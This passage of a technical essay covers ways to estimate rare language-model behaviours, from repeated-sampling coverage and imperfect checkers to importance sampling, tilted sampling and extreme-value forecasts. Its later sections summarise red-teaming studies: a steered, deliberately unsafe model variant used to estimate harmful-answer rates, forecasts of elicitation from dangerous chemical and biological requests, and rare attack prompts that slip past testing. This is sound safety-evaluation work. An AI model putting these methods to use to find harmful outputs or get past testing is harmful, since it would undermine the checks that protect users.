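Predictions are better when they use the spread of success rates across problems as well as the average, but the hardest problems can still make them wrong. For the smaller Llama on MATH, Bay and Yearick calculated an average success rate of 27% and a correlation of 0.48 between two draws on the same problem. This correlation is 0 if all problems are equally hard and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. A Beta distribution with these two values has a parameter a of about 0.29. Under this distribution,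 the model would leave 21% of problems unsolved after 100 draws and 5.5% after 10,000.

The measured figures were 17.1% and 1.6%. Of only 128 problems, 1.6% is two and 5.5% is seven, so the gap at 10,000 draws is about five problems. Lucky guesses could account for part of this gap, since they keep p from getting very close to zero.

### Can coordinated draws do better?

Independent draws often repeat one another. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, tried to prevent this in diffusion language models, which start with a blank output and fill in the positions over many steps, in no fixed order. Their program builds ten outputs at the same time. Once one output has a token in some position, the program lowers that token's score for the same position in the others. With one of the two models they tested, this raised coverage on GSM8K by 6.75 percentage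 points over independent draws.

They also prove that if coordination leaves the probabilities of each individual draw unchanged, it can increase the coverage of K draws by at most (1 − 1/K)^K over independent draws. This limit is 35 percentage points for ten draws and never more than 37 for any number of draws. Ten draws reach the limit only if p is one in ten and exactly one of the draws always succeeds. Coverage is then 100%, compared with 65% for independent draws.

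For a rare behaviour, the possible gain from coordinating the draws is negligible. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K draws succeeds can't exceed Kp, however they are coordinated. Independent draws already come close to this limit when Kp is small. When p is one in a million, 1,000 independent draws have a 0.09995% chance of a hit, and perfect coordination would raise it to 0.1%. Coordination can help much more only if it changes p, as Helcig and Jaggi's method can.

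### What sampling never reaches

Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited draws, a model would solve every problem if it gave every sequence some probability. In theory, language models do this, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. But like the infinite monkey theorem, this guarantee depends on unlimited draws. With 47 bits' worth of draws, a searcher has only about a 2^-53 chance of finding a target with 100 bits of rarity.

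The Pythia models' failure on CodeContests may be a case of this. But we can't tell from zero successes in 10,000 draws whether a problem is impossible for the model or its chance of success is just far below 1 in 10,000 (about 13 bits).

If a share of the problems has zero probability of being solved, coverage levels off at one minus that share, as Bay and Yearick show. With 10% of the problems out of reach, it can never pass 90%. Sometimes a problem appears out of reach because the benchmark is wrong. In 10,000 draws, the larger Llama never matched the reference answer to one GSM8K problem, and Brown and colleagues found that this answer was incorrect.

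*Truncated decoding* makes some probabilities exactly zero. Before choosing each token, the program discards the unlikely ones and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. There are several ways to decide which tokens to keep:

- *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.
- *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, such as 0.95.
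- *Min-p* sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

Suppose that after "A small dog ran across", a model gives "the" a probability of 96% and "our" a probability of 1%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only "the", so no number of draws can produce the sentence with "our". Without this truncation, "our" would add less than 7 bits to the rarity of the sentence.

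With truncation set to 0.95, rescaling multiplies the probability of each remaining token by at most 1/0.95, so a 20-token output that is still possible becomes at most 2.8 times as likely, a gain of 1.5 bits. But up to 64% of the 20-token sentences that the full distribution would have produced may contain at least one discarded token. A searcher looking for unusual outputs should therefore turn truncation off before drawing more samples.

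Without truncation, long outputs tend to go wrong, because each token depends on the ones before it and one odd choice can lead to others. Cao and colleagues found that in models with up to about 70 billion parameters, tokens become less predictable as the output gets longer, while in human text their predictability stays fairly steady. Truncation improves the quality of the text but reduces its diversity.

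Larger models may not remove the need for it soon. The error shrank only slowly with model size in prose, roughly as size to the power −0.05, and faster in computer code, at about −0.3. Training models to follow instructions also made their output less erratic, but it raised their log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction could in theory avoid raising log loss if another model can accurately predict how unpredictable the rest of a text will be, but their procedure is impractical to run.

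## Can a rare success be recognised once it is drawn?

A problem counts as solved under coverage if any draw succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one. To use the success, a searcher has to pick it out from the failures, which can be harder than producing it when the target is rare.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose again that a source hits the target once in a million draws. The checker accepts every hit, but it also wrongly accepts one failure in a thousand. In a million draws, it will accept on average one hit and about 1,000 failures. About 999 of every 1,000 accepted outputs are therefore failures, even though the checker judges about 99.9% of all outputs correctly.

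To generalise this, let t be the share of genuine hits that the checker accepts, and let f be the share of failures that it accepts, its *false-acceptance rate*. A draw is a genuine hit that passes with probability tp. It is a failure that passes with probability f(1 − p), which is almost exactly f when p is small. The ratio of genuine to false outputs among those accepted is therefore about

tp / f

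If at least half of the accepted outputs are to be genuine, f can't be larger than tp. If genuine ones are to outnumber false ones by c to 1, f can't be larger than tp/c. With p at one in a million and t = 1:

| False-acceptance rate | False outputs per genuine one | Share of accepted outputs that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |
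| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

A checker's acceptance adds log2(t/f) bits of evidence that an output is genuine, where t is the fraction of genuine successes it accepts and f is the fraction of failures it accepts. If t is close to 1 and f is one in a thousand, acceptance adds about 10 bits. A 20-bit target, which turns up about once in a million outputs, needs 20 bits to reach even odds, so this checker falls 10 bits short. Odds of 99 to 1 would take about 27 bits.

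Drawing more samples doesn't help, because each accepted output has the same chance of being genuine. In the example, a program that stops at the first accepted output will almost certainly stop within 5,000 draws, and that output has a 0.1% chance of being genuine. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success after n draws by at most nf. This loss is small for a common target. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.001, 20 draws succeed 88% of the time with a perfect checker, and the imperfect one lowers that by at most 2 percentage points. But a one-in-a-million target needs about a million draws, which makes nf 1,000, so the bound is useless unless f is far below p.

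It is also hard to confirm that the false-acceptance rate f is low enough. A checker that wrongly accepts one failure in 100,000 has a 37% chance of making no mistakes when tested on 100,000 known failures.

A weak checker can still be a useful filter. In the example it reduces a million outputs to about 1,001, which a person could read. If that person also wrongly accepts one failure in a thousand, but makes different mistakes from the checker, about one false output survives alongside the genuine one. Running the same checker twice would not achieve this, because repeated checks of one candidate are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out. If one failure in 10,000 passes the check every time, repeating the check cannot bring f below one in 10,000.

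### Exact and approximate checkers

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies every step of a proof, so a wrong proof should never pass, and no answer key is needed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used this method to check every solution that AI systems proposed to 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem.

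Numerical answers are also easy to check, but only against a known answer, so this method suits benchmarks better than new questions. A lucky guess will pass the check too.

Most programs have only a test suite, which tries a limited number of inputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that tests can miss unusual cases, while checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. Such false rejections matter less than false acceptances. A checker that rejects half of all genuine hits doubles the number of draws needed, an increase of one bit.

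For other tasks, the usual checkers are two kinds of language model, and both often accept wrong answers. A *reward model* is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and it gives each answer a score. A *language-model judge* is simply given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

### Coverage rises while voting stalls

Without a checker, a program can still choose by majority vote, returning the answer that occurs most often among its draws, even if that answer makes up less than half of them. Bay and Yearick call choosing a single answer *selection*, and they call the difference between coverage and selection the *identifiability gap*.

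Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. In 20 draws, the correct answer has a 99% chance of appearing at least once. But if the most common answer is selected by vote, more draws make the 30% answer more likely to win. A vote over thousands of draws is almost never right, even though a single draw is right 20% of the time. If no wrong answer had a share above 10%, the correct answer would almost always win with enough draws.

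Across a benchmark, the accuracy of voting therefore settles at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling*. They measured the gap on published logs from Llama models:

| Test and model | Draws per problem | Coverage | Accuracy of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 billion parameters | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| GSM8K, 70 billion parameters | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
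| MATH-500, 1 billion parameters | 256 | 88% | 45% |

On MATH-500, the accuracy of voting levelled off by about 64 draws. The correct answer made up more than half of the draws on only 20% of the problems, so most of the 45% that voting solved were problems where the model was wrong on at least half of the draws but its errors were spread across different answers.

The argument assumes that the order of the draws doesn't matter, that each problem has a single most common answer, and that the checker used to measure coverage is accurate. The last assumption is the weakest, because lucky guesses may account for some of the 43-point gap on MATH-500.

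*ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a very different task, locating the right place to click in a screenshot. With eight draws, a perfect selector would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single prediction, but choosing the most central of the eight points gained almost nothing. The correct location often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

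A behaviour with a hit probability of one in a million would win a vote only if every alternative were even rarer. Voting is therefore no use in a search for rare behaviour, which needs a checker that can recognise a success from the output itself. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) makes the same point about correct answers that are too uncommon to win a vote.

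### What happens when the tests are incomplete

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early study of imperfect checkers. It used two collections of short programming exercises, each with an ordinary test suite and a much more thorough one. Models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama wrote at least 50 programs per exercise. A program was accepted if it passed the ordinary tests, and the thorough tests showed which of the accepted programs were correct.

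One exercise was to find the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the thorough ones.

Weaker models produced more of these false successes, which limits how much repeated sampling can help them. If, for example, only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, more draws cannot raise its accuracy above 85%, and a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first try will always beat it. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited draws.

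They also found that false successes became more common as the number of draws grew. As with coverage, later successes come from the harder exercises, where p is small and the ratio tp/f is therefore small too.

To find when to stop drawing, they gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false success a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models they compared, even though drawing carried no penalty. At that penalty, accepting a program is worthwhile on average only if tp is more than 4f. With a weak enough model and a high enough penalty, it was best not to draw at all.

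These exercises were simple and the models are now old. The effect came largely from a subset of exercises with poor tests, so better tests would remove much of it. But the limit applies to a model of any age whenever the false-acceptance rate is above zero.

### Combining weak checkers

If several checkers make different mistakes, their evidence adds up. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by four, which is 2 bits of evidence. If ten such checkers made independent errors and all accepted the same output, they would supply 20 bits, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance of being correct to about even odds. But a correct output would pass all ten only 11% of the time.

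*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 checkers (reward models and language-model judges) and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. If two checkers make independent errors, they agree more often than chance only because both tend to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Weaver therefore measures how often each pair agrees, estimates the overall share of correct answers from five to ten labelled questions, and uses both to calculate each checker's rates of true and false acceptance. It also discards checkers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing when this doesn't fit the share of correct answers.

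The tests used MATH-500 and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 answers per question from a Llama model. For the smaller model, the checkers had at most 8 billion parameters.

| Model and test | First answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, average of four tests | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, average of four tests | 47.2% | 57.2% | 70.0% | 97.4% |
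| 70 billion parameters, GPQA science questions | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, GPQA science questions | 28.3% | 30.5% | 47.1% | 95.2% |

With the larger model, Weaver closed 79% of the gap between voting and coverage. The weighting was essential, since a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored only 69.1%. With the smaller model, Weaver closed only 32% of the gap.

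The smaller model still has higher coverage, perhaps because it guessed some multiple-choice answers correctly by luck. A checker cannot and should not turn such guesses into correct solutions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe selection as coverage multiplied by the chance that a correct answer gets the top score when there is one. For K draws, they write this chance as 1 − (1 − π)^(K^γ), where π reflects how reliably the checker picks out a correct answer and γ reflects how quickly this improves with more draws. Selection equals coverage only if the checker always ranks a correct answer first when there is one.

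The measured curves level off before selection catches up with coverage, so the fitted formula includes an explicit ceiling. Without it, the formula would imply that selection eventually catches up, because the second factor approaches 1 as K grows. For the larger model on MATH-500, the fitted ceiling was 93.7% for Weaver and 100% for coverage.

Rare successes are harder for such a system to recognise. Weaver had trouble picking out the correct answers on a set of olympiad problems where only about 10% of the smaller model's answers were correct. If only one answer in a million were correct, it would have to score higher than 999,999 failures. Fewer than one failure in a million could then score as well as the correct answer, which is the same condition on f as before.

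The labelled questions would not help either, because a few hundred labelled draws would almost certainly contain no genuine hit. The checkers' errors are also not fully independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

### When the target is specified loosely

A search finds whatever its checker accepts, which may differ from what the searcher wanted. In the running example, suppose the searcher uses a blind source and forgets to make the checker require an English sentence. By the earlier estimates, only one accepted output in 10^48 would be a sentence. A trained model would do far better with the same checker, because nearly everything it writes is English. The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the source as well as the checker.

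Even an exact checker can't make up for a loosely worded problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a first AI solution settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version. Members of an online forum identified the intended one, and the AI system then solved that too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected one candidate because, as worded, it followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets. A search could have satisfied that wording without addressing the real difficulty.

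The requirement that a problem be open is also loose, because a proof checker can't test whether a valid proof is new. Problem 397 had already been set in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open, and human experts evaluated the results. They classified 13 as addressed, of which five had apparently new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature.

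When the target can't be stated exactly, the searcher should keep a second, stricter check out of the search and apply it only to the accepted outputs. Stroebl and colleagues found false successes this way. With only the ordinary tests, they would have counted every accepted program as correct. A separate check matters even more when a search uses its scores to decide what to try next, as evolutionary search does, because it can then increasingly favour outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

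## How can one estimate the frequency of a behaviour nobody has seen?

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 outputs and the behaviour never appears. The behaviour may be impossible, or it may be rare enough to have been missed. The tester can't tell which from the count, but can use it to put an upper limit on the hit probability p.

### The rule of three

If each draw hits with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

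(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any larger, n draws would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time. After n draws without a hit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is no more than 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

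For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.0003. A system with that failure rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would require three billion clean tests. n clean tests show that the behaviour's rarity is at least log2(n) − 1.6 bits, which is 11.7 bits for 10,000 tests.

The true frequency p may be far below the limit. The rule assumes that the draws are independent, that they come from the same distribution as actual use, and that the checker catches every hit. If the checker catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also applies only to the inputs that the tester sampled. Ten thousand draws from one prompt give no limit for any other prompt. If the tester instead draws once from each of 10,000 prompts, the rule limits only the average frequency across prompts.

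Testing each prompt only once can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

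To estimate a frequency p far below 1/n, a tester needs more information than a count of hits. One possible source is some knowledge of what the hits look like.

### Drawing from a distribution that favours the target

*Importance sampling* means drawing from a distribution in which hits are common and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the original source and Q(x) its probability under the new one. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a hit and 0 otherwise. The hit probability is the sum of P(x) over all hits, and multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

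p = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The last expression is an average over draws from Q, so the program draws n outputs from Q, counts each hit as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by n.

In the running example, the source produces an e-free sentence once in a million draws. Suppose a modified source penalises tokens containing the letter e, making every e-free sentence 100,000 times more likely. One draw in ten is then a hit, and each hit has a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand draws give about 100 hits, so the estimate is 100 × 10^−5 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million draws to be as accurate.

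The estimate is correct on average if Q gives some probability to every hit that P can produce, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose sentences about dogs make up half of the target's original probability and sentences about fish the other half. The modified source writes a dog sentence once in ten draws, but a fish sentence only once in a billion. Nearly every run of 1,000 draws will contain no fish, so the estimate will be half the true value and will look precise. About one run in a million will contain a fish sentence, whose weight of 500 pushes the estimate to about 0.5 and brings the average over all runs up to the true value.

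The best possible Q produces only hits, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals p, so one draw gives the exact answer. Practical methods only approximate this Q, because building it exactly would require having already solved the problem.

### Four estimators on small models

Wu and Hilton compared two importance-sampling methods with two that don't search for hits. They tested them on transformer language models with one, two or four layers. The input was random, and the rare event was that a particular token received the model's highest score. They drew the inputs from eight distributions with independent tokens, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, English words in random order and scrambled Python code. Each method had the budget described earlier, about 65,000 model calls.

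The first importance-sampling method uses gradients to calculate how much each possible input token raises the target token's score on average. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely to be sampled. Because it treats each position separately, it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two input tokens match.

The second method favours whole inputs on which the target scores highly. The program cannot draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step, it proposes replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change using the Metropolis–Hastings rule. This rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability under Q.

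The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which estimates p from a distribution fitted to the model's internal values or scores on ordinary inputs. The simpler method records how far the target's score falls below the highest score, fits a normal distribution to this gap, and uses it to estimate the chance that the gap is zero or less.

The more elaborate method splits the internal values for each input into the component along a direction that favours the target and everything else. It then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent, although the split only guarantees that they are uncorrelated.

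Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
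| Recombined internal values | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, one position at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant represents plain sampling, which would almost never find a hit. Both importance-sampling methods did better than extrapolation on average, and the random walk did best on the largest model. Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

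Even the best results are rough. A method would get a loss of 1.5 if all its estimates were about 11 times too high, or if all were nearly 4 times too low. The results also varied widely with the input distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another.

Importance sampling fails if the search can't find a hit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an extreme case in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of its work. Suppose a model outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the output as random, we can immediately estimate the string's probability as 2^−256.

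Extrapolation can handle such cases only if its assumptions about the internal values hold. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling, so the remaining error must come mainly from the assumption of independence.

### A later test of the same estimators

A zero estimate has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester looking for an unseen behaviour does not have. The objection is serious because the table describes the corrected estimates.

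Parulekar and Liu worked in the same setting with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the target, so it returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

Another method is based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The program starts with a population of samples and discards those that score below a threshold. It copies the survivors, varies the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold, then raises the threshold and repeats. If half the samples survive each round, an event that takes 30 rounds to reach has a probability of about one in a billion.

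Parulekar and Liu applied this to a model's internal values instead of its input text. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, which a tester worried about a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer. Splitting's weakness is that it samples from a fitted distribution of internal values, which may not match the real one.

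### Importance sampling for whole answers

These experiments are some way from practice, because a single unwanted token is easy to filter out. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a model's full response to a given request is harmful, as judged by another language model.

Their Q is a deliberately unsafe version of the model under test. To build it, they compare the model's average internal values on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference while the model writes. They can bring this version closer to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token. They can also use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and let the original model write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under P and Q and cancel out of the weight, so the weights vary less.

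With 1,000 draws per request, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, a gain of 3 to 4 bits, and could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 draws. The gain may be larger for rarer behaviour, but 10,000 ordinary draws can't confirm estimates far below 10^−4. Because the method estimates how often the judge accepts an answer, false acceptances can outnumber correct ones when p is very small.

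Importance sampling works by making failures common, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out could be dangerous if the failures are severe. An agent with access to real systems may do damage during the test, whereas harmful text can stay in a log file.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require building an unsafe one. The method uses the model's internal values to identify unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the target behaviour, and regularly shifts computation towards them. In methods of this type, the copies of an unfinished answer share its weight, so extra copies don't inflate the estimate. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on both small and large models. The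 gain depends on whether the internal values predict that behaviour early enough to guide the sampling.

### Tilting the distribution and regrowing the text

Physicists have methods for studying rare events, such as abrupt changes of state in materials. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to text. It estimates how often TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, writes something very hard to read.

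Their score was the automated readability index:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

A text scoring 1 suits a child of five or six, and one scoring 14 suits a university student. The e-free sentence about the dog has 66 letters in 19 words and scores about 4.4. Every completion had 100 tokens and continued the same prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros.

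The method draws from a *tilted* version of the model's distribution:

P_λ(x) = P(x) × e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

Here φ(x) is the score, λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = −0.5, each extra point of reading difficulty multiplies an output's relative probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If one output scores ten points higher than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 148.

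A language model can't draw from the tilted distribution directly, because the score depends on the whole text. The program instead builds a chain of texts:

1. It starts with an ordinary completion.
2. It cuts the text at a random position and lets the model write a new ending.
3. It always accepts the new text if the tilt favours it. Otherwise, it accepts it with probability e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)) and keeps the old text if it doesn't.
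4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

With λ = −0.5, for example, the program has a 13.5% chance of accepting a text that scores four points lower. Because the model writes the new endings, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The program therefore needs only the model's text and the score, so outsiders can apply the method to a model whose weights are secret.

Dorman and colleagues ran chains towards both hard and easy text, with ten tilts of increasing strength in each direction. To recover the original probabilities, they combined all the samples and weighted each one to correct for how much the tilts had favoured it. This is importance sampling with a mixture of distributions as Q. The constants Z(λ) are unknown, but the program can estimate them together if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping ranges of scores.

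For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million completions directly, or about 420 million tokens. The chains used a similar number of tokens, including 200,000 direct completions. Direct sampling found few or no examples at the extremes. The tilted samples covered the whole range of scores and gave estimates for probability densities that the researchers describe as "orders of magnitude" smaller than direct sampling could reach, though they do not give an exact factor. By the rule of three, an outcome that never appears in 4.2 million draws has a probability below about 7 in 10 million, so any actual estimate below that bound is a substantial gain.

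The whole analysis, including a second score, used about a billion tokens. Google's models process that many within a few seconds, based on the monthly total that Dorman and colleagues cite, so the computation required would not by itself stop a large developer from using the method.

It is harder to know whether the chains have run long enough. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10% of each run and dropped any tilt at which parallel chains disagreed too much. They then doubled the number of steps to see how much the results changed. At the extremes, some estimates changed by almost as much as their final value. They conclude that these estimates are likely to be the right order of magnitude. This conclusion is reasonable if the earlier estimate was about twice the final one, but not if it was close to zero.

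Strongly tilted chains often got stuck. Once a text has an extreme score, nearly every new ending scores lower and is unlikely to be accepted. The start of the text also rarely changes, because a cut near the beginning discards almost everything that made the score extreme.

Some of the highest-scoring texts consisted largely of one syllable repeated dozens of times. The index treats the result as a very long word, and so as very hard to read, while the model gives the repetition a high probability. The estimate for such scores therefore measures how often the formula gives a high number, which is not quite the same as how often the model writes difficult prose.

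The method also needs a score that varies gradually. With a yes-or-no score, every failed text has the same value, so the chain accepts every change from one failure to another, just as it would without the tilt. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a related score instead, such as a count of the words in the text that often appear in unsafe answers. This helps only if outputs with higher scores are closer to the target.

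The main experiment used only one prompt. In a further test with four other prompts, the tilted estimates usually reached further into the extremes, but not at the low end for one prompt. Each prompt has its own distribution of completions, so the tester has to estimate its probabilities separately.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A deployed model receives many different prompts, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a much smaller test set to predict how bad the worst prompts will be (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

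The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and a prompt with one of one in a billion will both usually pass a single test, but a tester who can measure these probabilities can use the difference between them.

As the number of prompts grows, so does the highest elicitation probability among them. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the *Gumbel distribution*, applies to the score

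ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. In the upper tail of such a distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The *Gumbel-tail method* fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the riskiest prompt's bits of rarity by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (20 bits) and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000 (13.3 bits), so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 0.2% (8.9 bits) for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% (5.9 bits) for the riskiest of 100,000.

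In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to obtain the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specified answer, which requires no sampling.

They compared their forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts instead of only the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

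| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, one draw per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts in the last row used 1,000 test prompts. The baseline does badly because most prompts provide little information about the most dangerous ones. However, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50.

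Jones and colleagues report that 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000. Across all the settings in which they forecast the highest elicitation probability, including test sets of only 100 prompts, 72% were that close. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

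For safety, it matters whether a forecast is too low. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. The Gumbel-tail forecasts therefore tended to be too high.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17. This test is closer to real misuse, but the forecasts had less room to be wrong by many powers of ten, because the smallest nonzero estimate from 100 or 500 answers is 1% or 0.2%, respectively.

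The method fails if the dangerous prompts are of a different kind from those in the test set. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and in that case a line through its ten highest scores cannot predict the phrase's effect. Yet the phrase has an 83% chance of appearing in 90,000 prompts.

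The forecasts also cover only simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts. Angell and colleagues later combined extreme value theory with their importance-sampling estimates and reported accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on prompts outside the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains the system so that a fixed forecasting method works well on it. The training repeatedly splits the tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment.

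### When use differs from testing

All these estimates are for a particular distribution of inputs. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the overall failure rate can grow by a factor of at most k, because each input's contribution can grow by no more than that. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit of 0.03% becomes 3% if k is 100.

An attacker can make k extremely large. If a successful attack prompt had a probability of 2^-60 in the test distribution, the testers would almost certainly never have seen it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time, which raises its frequency by a factor of 2^60. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of prompts people send, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

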